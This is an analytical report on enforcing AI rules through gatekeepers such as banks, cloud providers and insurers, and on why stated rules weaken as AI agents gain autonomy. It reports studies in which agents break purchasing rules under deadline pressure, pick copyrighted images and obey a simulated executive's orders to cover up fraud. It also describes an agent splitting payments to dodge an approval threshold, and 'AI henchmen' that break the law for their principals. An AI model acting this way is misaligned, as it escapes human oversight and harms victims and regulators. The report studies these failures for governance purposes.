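# Enforcement Leverage Points for AI Rules, and the Limits of Declarative Governance for Autonomous Systems

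## What leverage points are and which firms hold them

A leverage point for enforcing artificial intelligence (AI) rules is something that a regulated company or system needs and that another party can withhold, limit or make conditional. Examples include advanced chips, rented servers, bank accounts and entries in a company register. Leverage points matter because AI rules are easier to pass than to enforce. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since repealed, both lacked robust mechanisms for verifying compliance and responding to violations.

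Few people would object to a rule that an AI agent that moves money must have a responsible person and must stop when that person withdraws authority. Suppose a parliament enacts this rule, and a small importer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The owner notices payments to a firm she has never heard of and withdraws the agent's authority. The agent keeps paying, in clear breach of the rule, perhaps because of a software fault or because somebody has hijacked it. Her bank could stop the payments by freezing the account. The company that runs the underlying model could cut off the agent's access, the company that rents out the server could switch the server off, and merchants could decline the orders. Parliament can only require or encourage those firms to act.

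In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agency is the degree to which a system plans, acts, gets resources and continues without human direction. A program that drafts payments for a clerk to approve has little agency, while one that finds suppliers, pays them and rents its own servers would have a great deal. The responsible person is the human or company legally answerable for what the agent does. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from disclaiming responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously, according to *Mapping AI Policy*.

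Declarative governance is governing by stated rules, which set out what people must or must not do and depend on those people to comply. A rule backed by a fine is still declarative, because the people it applies to still decide whether to obey. A chokepoint is a leverage point that very few suppliers hold. A gatekeeper is the party that controls a leverage point and can refuse service to a rule-breaker. In the importer's case, the account is the leverage point and the bank is the gatekeeper.

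### Before, during and after a breach

Most law is enforced after someone breaks it, when a regulator or a victim finds the wrongdoer, proves the breach and collects a fine or damages. This requires an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction whom a court can compel to pay or serve a sentence. *Mapping AI Policy* names foreign adversaries, anonymous bad actors and autonomous AI systems as cases where that condition often fails. Fines and damages also do little to deter a judgment-proof defendant, one with too little to lose, such as a shell company with an empty account. Even for a solvent defendant, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so spending on detection may do more good than raising the maximum fine. Victims bear the loss until they recover damages, and they can sue only if they can afford to.

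Withholding supplies beforehand avoids some of this. A bank that will not open an account for an agent until a named person accepts responsibility enforces the rule before any money moves. This suits harms that are irreversible or that unfold faster than a court can act. But somebody has to predict the harm, and a general-purpose technology has so many uses that the prediction will often be too broad. The same bank may turn away a charity because its paperwork is unusual, even though its bookkeeping agent is harmless.

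Some firms can also disable a system while the breach is still going on. Heim and colleagues include this among the possible powers of cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power in their data centres, and give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. The speed of enforcement depends on what is being supplied. A cloud provider can revoke access in real time, whereas a company placed on an export-control list may feel the effect only after a lag. The duty to stop when the responsible person withdraws authority depends almost entirely on this kind of enforcement, because fines come too late to stop a payment and checks at account opening happen before that person has changed their mind.

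### Gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who might be able to prevent misconduct, even though they are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He focused on what he called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, a company that plans a fraudulent share sale needs lawyers and accountants, and the sale stalls if they decline to take part.

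Kraakman did not think that everyone who could help should have to. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have no private incentive to prevent it, or too weak a one.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer might turn.
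- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a duty to police customers affects honest ones too. The importer's bank may meet these conditions reasonably well. A bank already has a private reason to stop unauthorised payments when it bears the loss, so the case for a legal duty rests on payments where someone else bears it. The condition that wrongdoers can't easily go elsewhere is harder to satisfy, because there are many banks and many other ways to pay.

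Gatekeepers also vary in how much they have to do. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower reports misconduct it detects to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with parties who fail a simple test, and a chaperone uses a long relationship with a client to monitor and influence the client's conduct in detail. A bank acts as a bouncer if it turns away any agent without a named responsible person, which is fairly cheap. If it also has to judge whether each payment matches what that person intended, it becomes a chaperone, which costs far more.

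Liability rules can discourage firms from monitoring what passes through their services, as two early American cases recounted by Zittrain show. In 1991 a court ruled for CompuServe, an online service, treating it as a passive distributor of an allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy had undertaken to screen out objectionable messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress superseded the decision by statute in 1996. A law that made banks or cloud providers liable for the agents they had examined, and excused firms that never looked, would also discourage them from looking.

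Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists the well-known flaws: gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they must monitor, they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and when several work on one transaction, their monitoring can leave gaps. He examines a fix that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels adapted from anti-money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator and receive immunity if they continued to act in good faith.

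Tuch supports the proposal but finds the immunity very hard to calibrate. If it is read narrowly, an underwriter who reports a suspicion could end up worse off, because the suspicion is a red flag that triggers a duty to check more thoroughly, while a broad reading lets the underwriter file the report and then stop checking. A more basic doubt is whether gatekeeper liability is worth having at all. It is worth having only if, alongside direct liability for the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, which is difficult if not impossible to establish. The case for gatekeeper liability seems somewhat stronger for AI agents, at least where the agent's operator is anonymous, abroad or broke, because direct liability deters very little in those cases.

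### Technical design as regulation

Technology can block an action without a gatekeeper deciding to refuse it. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture is the physical world as people find it and, online, the software and hardware that Lessig calls code. Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, while architecture constrains them at the moment of action, as a brick wall does. Law can also work through the other three constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban it directly, or it can tax cigarettes, fund advertisements against them or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine.

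Lessig's most useful example concerns children and online pornography. Websites in 1999 could not tell that a user was a child, as a shopkeeper can, so laws that depended on the user's age were hard to enforce. He imagined a statute requiring browser makers to offer a children's mode that signalled to websites that the user was a minor, and requiring websites to block harmful material when they received the signal. He expected little trouble enforcing the requirement on browser makers, because two companies produced 90% of browsers and were "too prominent to hide". A payment system could work in a similar way, with software that released money only while it held a current authorisation from the responsible person. If she withdrew it, the next payment would fail without anyone at the bank having to make a decision.

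That convenience has drawbacks. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to Lessig, objects that software is neither law nor architecture. It identifies four distinguishing features of software, which are that its rules are rigid, its workings may be hidden, people cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. All four apply to an automatic payment stop. One fault in the authorisation check could block honest payrolls across a whole bank, and the customers might never learn why. Somebody also has to choose what the software blocks. Lessig argued in a magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, that people always make this choice, and that a government that stands aside leaves it to the people who write the code.

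### Regulatory intermediaries

Scholars of regulation use "intermediary" as a wider term than "gatekeeper". *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds the intermediary to the usual two-party model of regulator and target. An intermediary stands between the two and may provide expertise, help to implement a rule, monitor targets or build trust. A gatekeeper acting for a regulator is an intermediary, but many intermediaries have no power to refuse anyone access or service.

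Airlines and banks are the standard examples of intermediaries that can refuse service to enforce rules. Heim and colleagues describe aviation rules that require airlines to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in response to specified violations. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks to identify their customers, document their activity and block illicit transfers. In both industries, firms need to identify customers to know whom to refuse, so an airline that never checked passports could not keep banned passengers off its planes.

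Heim and colleagues propose a comparable role for companies that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Those companies would secure their infrastructure, keep records of its use, verify customers and some of their activities, and in some cases enforce rules by restricting access. The proposal is meant to complement the rules on AI developers.

A firm can also enforce rules through its contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* describes a form of governance in which firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those they find in violation. Under this model, a bank could require every payment company that uses its accounts to name a responsible person for each agent it serves. Regulators who are short of resources gain a good deal from this arrangement, but if they design it poorly, they also create a large area of unaccountable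 private authority.

### What an AI system depends on

*Mapping AI Policy* sorts the actors around an AI system into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and is the source of the market shares in the table. An agent that acts in the economy also needs electricity, a means of payment and, for many purposes, a registered company behind it.

| What the system needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|
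| Chips | Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators, or the data centre's owner where it generates its own power |
| Cloud servers | Chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud; Heim and colleagues also count Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent among the notable providers |
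| Training data | Web scrapers, crowdsourcing platforms and data-labelling companies such as Scale AI |
| Models | For a hosted model, which runs on company servers and which users reach over the internet, the developer (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others) or its partner; for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whoever holds a copy |
| Payments | Banks, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and payment processors |
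| Merchants and platforms | Sellers and marketplaces such as Amazon for goods, TaskRabbit for human labour, Meta for an audience |
| Legal registration | Government registrars, such as Companies House in the United Kingdom |

Some firms belong in more than one row, and others have ties across rows. Google rents out servers, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them. OpenAI has a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic has ties to both Amazon and Google. A gatekeeper may therefore have to refuse service to its own partner or to another department of the same company, which is an acute form of Tuch's problem of financial dependence. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal use.

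### Six tests of a leverage point

These suppliers range from some that could enforce a given rule to others that could do almost nothing to enforce it. Six questions help to tell them apart, drawing on Kraakman's conditions and the enforcement factors in *Mapping AI Policy*.

1. Need: does the system fail without the supply? An agent with no means of payment cannot move money at all, whereas a lack of the best chips matters less if more efficient methods let ordinary hardware do the same work.
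2. Concentration: how few suppliers would have to act? Regulators can supervise three large cloud providers far more easily than a million online shops, though the same concentration lets governments turn supply against rival states, a practice that political scientists call weaponized interdependence.
3. Visibility of breaches: can the gatekeeper tell that a customer is breaking the rule? A marketplace sees every order but often cannot determine whether an AI agent placed it.
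4. Ability to refuse: can the gatekeeper cut off the supply in practice, and in time? A cloud provider can end a customer's access today, while a chipmaker ordinarily has no such hold on a chip it sold last year.
5. Lack of substitutes: can the rule-breaker get the same thing elsewhere, legally or illegally? Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, and Zittrain observed that the defeat had no practical impact on the distribution and use of software like Grokster's.
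6. Precision: does refusal hit only the rule-breaker? Freezing one account stops one customer, whereas a limit on chip exports constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development.

Few suppliers will do well on every question, and those in concentrated industries tend to do poorly on the last one. Only a handful of firms operate at the most concentrated stages of the chip industry, but a chip designer cannot tell the importer's agent from a fraudster's. Merchants and payment companies are much closer to the transaction and can target far more precisely, but there are a great many of them. The largest platforms also process billions of transactions, so even a low error rate in screening would catch millions of innocent ones.

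## When a stated rule is enough, and how agency weakens it

Plenty of rules work without a gatekeeper. If parliament tells importers to name a responsible person for every AI agent that moves money, most established companies will do it, because they have assets, a reputation and a lawyer who reads new statutes. Nobody has to threaten their bank accounts. Leverage points matter where this ordinary obedience gives out. A stated rule can usually stand on its own if it meets five conditions:

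1. Addressee: the rule applies to somebody who can owe a legal duty and whom a court can reach.
2. Clarity: the addressee can tell what the rule requires in the case at hand.
3. Detection: somebody is reasonably likely to notice a breach and trace it to the addressee.
4. Sanction: the penalty matters enough to the addressee to outweigh the gain.
5. Time: somebody can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible.

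A rule can survive the failure of one condition. Weak detection does little damage if nearly everyone wants to comply, and slow intervention does little damage if money can repair the harm afterwards. Greater agency puts pressure on all five at once, though. The importer's payment software could sit at any of four levels:

- A tool drafts payments, and the owner sends each one.
- A supervised agent pays routine invoices itself, while the owner watches and approves the large ones.
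- A delegated agent runs supplier relations for months, uses other agents for parts of the job and sends the owner a monthly summary.
- A self-financing agent earns its own income, pays for its own servers and could keep running after the owner's company closed.

| Condition | Tool | Supervised agent | Delegated agent | Self-financing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The owner, who makes every payment | The owner, who sets the limits | The owner, though several companies and other agents shape each decision | Possibly nobody a court can find |
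| Clarity | A person applies the rule each time | A person handles the odd cases | The agent handles cases that nobody foresaw | The agent does so with nobody to correct it |
| Detection | The owner sees every payment | The owner sees the large ones | Auditors read logs afterwards | Only suppliers and trading partners see anything |
| Sanction | Falls on the person who decides | Falls on the person who supervises | Falls on somebody who made few of the decisions | Falls on whatever money the agent holds |
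| Time to intervene | Before each payment | Within minutes | After days or weeks | Once somebody finds a supplier that can cut the agent off |

The levels shade into one another. An owner can move an agent along the scale without noticing, just by approving fewer payments each month.

### What a fine can deter

The economist Gary Becker formalised the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) summarise it in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*: rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation. If p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the violator, F is the fine and g is the gain from breaking the rule, then a fine deters only if

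p × F > g

Suppose a payments company can make an extra $1 million by running agents with no responsible person behind them. The fine is $10 million, and the regulator catches 5% of offenders. The expected fine is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000, so the company can expect to gain $500,000 by breaking the rule. To remove that profit, the regulator would need a fine above $20 million or a detection rate above 10%. Bad publicity adds to the real penalty, and a cautious board may comply even when the expected fine is well below the gain. But greater agency tends to strengthen the incentive to break the rule. An agent can repeat a small breach thousands of times at almost no cost, which raises the total gain, and each breach may be too small for anyone to investigate.

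Raising a fine adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what can be collected from the violator. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the payments company holds only $200,000 and has already moved the $1 million gain out of reach. A $10 million fine and a $20 million fine would each cost it $200,000, leaving it $800,000 ahead even if it were certain to be caught. At a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is $10,000. If a court can still recover the gain, the company stands to lose $1.2 million, so freezing the money early deters such a company more than raising the fine does.

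Owners of delegated agents can create this situation deliberately, by putting each agent in its own thinly funded company. A human director of such a company may still fear prison, but AI agents lack that fear of personal liability, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, count among the most powerful constraints on human lawbreaking. Losing money might not even change a self-financing agent's behaviour, since that depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

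### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Someone has to look for violations to detect them. If a delegated agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, a full review takes 833 hours a day. That would require about 104 people on eight-hour shifts, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Most firms would review a sample instead. Reviewing 5% of the actions takes about 42 hours a day, the work of between five and six people. Even if they recognise every breach they review, a single improper payment has only a 5% chance of discovery, the same chance that was too low to deter the payments company. Random sampling is much better at catching repeated breaches. If the agent makes 20 improper payments, reviewers have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling therefore suits persistent faults but gives poor protection against one large theft.

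A sensible firm would also send every large or unusual payment to a person and let software check the rest. Software can easily confirm that a responsible person is on file, but it will struggle to confirm that a supplier is genuine. How the agent reached its result may also matter. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that examines an agent's whole record of actions, because an outcome can look compliant even when the agent broke rules along the way. Reading whole records takes longer than checking results, so five minutes per action may be too low an estimate.

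Other AI systems could do much of this reading. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones among the most promising safety proposals, because unassisted people will eventually be unable to judge what more capable systems are doing. The problem then is to establish that the monitor deserves trust. The monitor also needs the power to block an action, since reading a log afterward can't stop a payment that has already been made. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that regulators face a similar problem, because intermittent oversight does not equip them to supervise agents or to intervene in their actions when necessary.

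### Why detailed rules leave gaps

Parliament might respond by writing more detailed rules. Suppose it requires the owner's approval for any payment above $10,000 to a new supplier. An agent whose goal is to settle invoices quickly may find that it can avoid the delay by splitting a $12,000 payment into two of $6,000. If an amendment bans splitting, the agent may find that it can pay through an existing supplier instead. Each amendment closes one route, but a system that tries many routes will tend to find another, even without malice.

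Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this difficulty to a familiar one in economics. No contract can specify what each party should do in every circumstance, and no developer can fully specify the goal an AI agent is trained to pursue. Nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. A human employee fills the gaps in her instructions with common sense and judgement about what her employer would accept, whereas an agent fills them with whatever its training rewarded, which may be different.

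Pricing shows how an agent can produce the result a rule is meant to prevent without committing the act it forbids. Cartel law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, competing repeatedly in the same market, settled on prices above the competitive level. There is also some evidence of this from Germany's retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Customers pay the cartel price, but a prosecutor may find no agreement.

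A broader rule, such as "pay only genuine debts", leaves fewer gaps but demands more judgement. Some researchers would instead write law as executable code. Wiles (2026) argues in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can govern an AI system without understanding its reasoning, by stating what it must, may and must not do and then checking whether it complied. Tax software already applies law as code, which works because most of the inputs are numbers and most of the reasoning is arithmetic.

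Ordinary legal language is much harder to formalize. Wiles asked GPT-4, now an old model, to translate four English legal statements into a formal logic for norms. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those put obligations on the wrong people. His own implementation also does not reason about what someone must do after a breach, as in his example of a cottage that must not have a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it does. The importer's rule raises this kind of question, because somebody has to specify what an agent should do about half-finished payments once it has carried on without authority.

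Even a perfectly drafted rule may have been written only with humans in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI systems. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around market manipulation safeguards designed for human traders. Many offences also require intent, a concept courts can't easily apply to software.

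### Who decided?

Delegation makes it harder to say whose decision led to a breach. Suppose the importer's agent asks a second company's agent to find a cheaper supplier and a third agent to handle the currency exchange, and the money ends up with a fraudster. The first agent accepted a recommendation, the second ranked suppliers by price, and the third converted dollars into euros. The owner set the goal but was away while the agents carried it out.

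Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. The EU's AI Act divides duties among model developers, the providers of systems built on those models and the organisations that deploy the systems. This division assumes that human roles are clearly separate and risks are fairly stable. They argue that AI agents widen the gaps in what each party knows about the others, and that duties to disclose information do not fix the resulting fragmentation of responsibility.

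They describe a case with trivial stakes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine and later added a second AI agent as its "CEO". Performance improved at Anthropic's offices, but the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it. The instructions, the model, the supervising agent and the customers who haggled with the system all contributed to the loss.

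A legislature can settle the legal question by declaring one person answerable no matter who made the decision, as the responsible-person rule does. This restores the first condition on paper, but it doesn't give that person any more control over the agent, and victims will gain little if the person is a stand-in with no money.

### Making the agent itself obey

O'Keefe and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. They argue that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, it should also require the people who build and use agents to ensure that they are designed to refuse illegal orders. These "law-following AIs" would be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law.

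This does not require giving AI agents rights. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "legal actor" as an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law can attribute to the entity itself. An AI agent could have duties without rights, since the law already separates the two for young children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that agents are only tools by comparing them to a knife. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. Developers and users would also remain responsible.

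Earlier scholars mostly assumed that somebody would have to translate a few laws into code before a machine could follow them. Current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the applicable law, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and recorded reasoning. A legislature could instead drop the mental element from some rules for agents. For example, it could forbid an agent to make false statements to obtain someone's property, whether or not the agent knew they were false.

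O'Keefe and colleagues fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its principal (the person it acts for) and breaks the law whenever that seems advantageous. A henchman avoids violations that the authorities can easily detect and trace. Becker's formula describes its behavior well, except that only the principal's exposure counts. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prison in a US state that has strong immunity from lawsuits. A human warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine can be sued personally, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue under the relevant civil rights statute, because it applies only to "persons".

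Law-following AI would meet several of the five conditions at once. The agent becomes an addressee of the rule, interprets it at the moment of action, and refuses before the harm occurs. Police and regulators could spend less on detection if most agents reliably obeyed. Existing law also provides a good argument for the proposal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the law of agency developed on the assumption that human agents keep their own obligation to obey the law. Without a similar obligation for AI agents, a company that replaced its employees with software that simply follows its orders would escape a constraint it has always faced.

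But the proposal works only if developers can build agents that reliably obey, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for any set of constraints. Someone must also decide which laws agents should follow and how much legal risk they may run. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus. Finally, henchmen must be hard for criminals to get, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that there may be a market for them by default.

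AI companies have taken some steps in this direction by publishing documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Developers can train models to choose answers that fit these principles, and outsiders can test the models against them. But the documents are still stated rules that a company addresses to its own product. According to figures that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, found that it correctly refused between 85% and 99% of requests that violated policy. It complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable requests, an error rate that would make it hard for a bank to keep its customers.

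### Tests of whether agents obey

Several tests published in 2026 give some idea of how far current models are from following law reliably. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a purchasing chatbot in a simulated company. The chatbot's instructions included a rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to vendors certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so following the rule cost an extra $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the threatened penalty and the pressure from colleagues, and ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models.

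| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine, urgent request, told to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 8 |

Ten of the twelve models always complied when given a plain command with no mention of a fine. Becker's theory can't explain this, since the expected penalty was zero. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Gemini's compliance fell to 34%. That is roughly what the theory predicts for an actor that can save $2,400 by taking a small risk. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's 2000 study of daycare centres, in which fining parents for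 late pick-ups made them late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

Under a plain command, five of the twelve models showed no change, and several of the other falls are small enough to be noise, although the paper's introduction reports a substantial fall in all the models. The overall compliance rates, which ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, count some lawful choices as failures, because one of the three wordings told the agent that certification was not mandatory.

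Deadlines reduced compliance the most. When the wording was neutral, the fine small and the request urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked restored only Qwen to full compliance. This result is more worrying than the averages because real offices have deadlines every day. Visible enforcement helped at least some models a good deal. Telling Grok that the authorities had fined another company raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Auditors would also have had evidence to use, because 96% of violations came with an explanation that mentioned the rule.

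Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested a different law in *Copyright-Bench*. They asked eleven models to pick images for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a pool of 100 copyrighted photographs and 100 similar ones in the public domain. The agents could check each image's status by opening its metadata. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the agents chose copyrighted images in about 38% to 50% of runs, depending on the model and the task. Random picks would infringe half the time, so some agents did no better than chance. The rate for people was similar, at 36%.

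An explicit reminder to respect copyright reduced the violation rate to between 10% and 25% for the models and between zero and 7% for people. Telling the agent not to worry about licences reduced violations in all the proprietary models but increased them in all the open-weight ones, to as much as 67%. In about 45% of the 100 violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the metadata. In others, it assumed that the user had already cleared the rights. An agent can therefore break the law without considering it, so following the law requires a habit of checking as well as a willingness to refuse.

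The models differed even more in how they responded to criminal orders. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive gave each model illegal instructions in ten runs of a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, Grok-4 obeyed half the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

Agents' obedience to a statute addressed to them today would vary widely with the model a company chose. A company that wanted an agent that would break the law for it could run these same tests and pick a model that failed them. The results do not show that law-following AI is impossible, however. O'Keefe and colleagues never expected agents to follow the law by default, and stronger models have appeared since the tests.

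### Obedience without fear

Fear of punishment is only part of why people obey the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued, in Okamoto and colleagues' summary, that people obey mainly because they regard the authority behind the law as legitimate. If he is right, calculations based on fines alone underestimate people's willingness to comply. The importer may name a responsible person even though she knows nobody will check, because she accepts that parliament has the right to ask her to. This sort of compliance needs little enforcement, but people must know the rule and believe that the authorities made it fairly and apply it evenly. The daycare study suggests that a clumsy fine can undermine such compliance.

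Okamoto and colleagues find that the most obedient models in their test behaved in line with Tyler's theory, since they followed the rule whatever the penalty. This finding is only about behaviour, and a model trained to follow a company's instructions would behave the same way with no view about the state's authority. It would presumably follow an illegitimate rule just as reliably.

For now, a rule's legitimacy affects an agent mainly through the people around it. A law-abiding owner will choose a careful model, set limits and pay attention to warnings. As the agent's agency grows, she makes fewer of the decisions, so her respect for the law affects less of what the agent does. Her respect for the law also does nothing to stop a thief who hijacks the agent. If an agent finances itself and nobody supervises it, there may be no law-abiding person left for the rule to influence.

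### Liability and insurance

A legislature could also make those who profit from agents strictly liable. A developer or deployer would then pay for the harm its agent causes, even if it took reasonable care, and the victim would not have to show which of several companies was careless. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties, where the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. Other scholars would extend to agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. O'Keefe and colleagues support such measures as a complement to their own, but note that employers are liable only when the employee has committed a tort, so a court would still need some way to call the agent's behaviour wrongful.

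Shavell's problem also affects safety spending. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million in harm, and a $5,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a solvent owner who must pay for it will buy the safeguard. An owner with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so her expected loss is $2,000 a year. Strict liability therefore gives her some reason to be careful, but not enough for her to rationally spend $5,000 on the safeguard.

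Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the law requires cover for the full $1 million, an insurer will charge about $10,000 a year, plus its costs, for an agent without the safeguard and much less for one with it. The owner then saves money by buying the safeguard. An insurer may also inspect an agent before covering it, demand limits on what it can spend, and refuse to cover the riskiest agents.

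This can happen only if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place, because an owner who pays the same premium either way has little reason to add it. The insurer also needs a record of past losses to set a price, which is hard to get for a new technology. It must also account for many claims arriving together, since thousands of agents may run on the same model and one fault could cause losses for all their owners on the same day. Someone has to check that every agent is insured, and a bank would be an obvious candidate because it could refuse to serve uninsured agents. Liability and insurance also provide only payment after the event, which makes up for a supplier's lost money much better than for an irreversible injury.

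### How much backing a rule needs

Stated rules have some use against autonomous systems. Most of the models in the purchasing test obeyed a plain command when nothing conflicted with it, and the copyright reminder more than halved violations in every model. Solvent companies with known addresses respond to fines and lawsuits whether or not they use agents. Stated rules are also necessary for every other kind of enforcement. For example, a bank can't sensibly turn away agents that lack a responsible person until a rule establishes who counts as one.

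A more defensible claim is that stated rules need more backing as agency grows, and that the right backing depends on which condition has failed. Better drafting helps when a rule is unclear, but a company with no assets to pay a penalty needs insurance or a deposit paid in advance. If the agent acts too fast, somebody must be able to stop it while it is running. Scale matters too, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and breaks a rule in 1% of them commits 100 breaches a day. The same error rate in a tool that drafts a few invoices would be a minor nuisance, and the owner would catch most of the mistakes.

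O'Keefe and colleagues also want safeguards beyond good design. In high-stakes settings, they would require anyone deploying an agent to demonstrate beforehand that it follows the law. They also consider technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. These safeguards would depend on a licensing authority willing to refuse permission and cloud providers able to deny access.

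## How stated rules have fared with companies and AI agents

Several stated rules for AI already have a track record. AI companies made public promises to the White House in 2023, New York City began regulating hiring software the same year, and developers set limits for the agents they test. Outsiders can see much less of what the companies do than of what they publish.

### Promises to the White House

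The Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having people probe their models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

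In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found adequate documentation. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest. The average company scored just over half the points. OpenAI scored highest with 25, while Apple got four.

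The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps market them.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may guard its model weights carefully without saying so, which could even be safer, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some points are also weak evidence of compliance. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images without doing anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with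 child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

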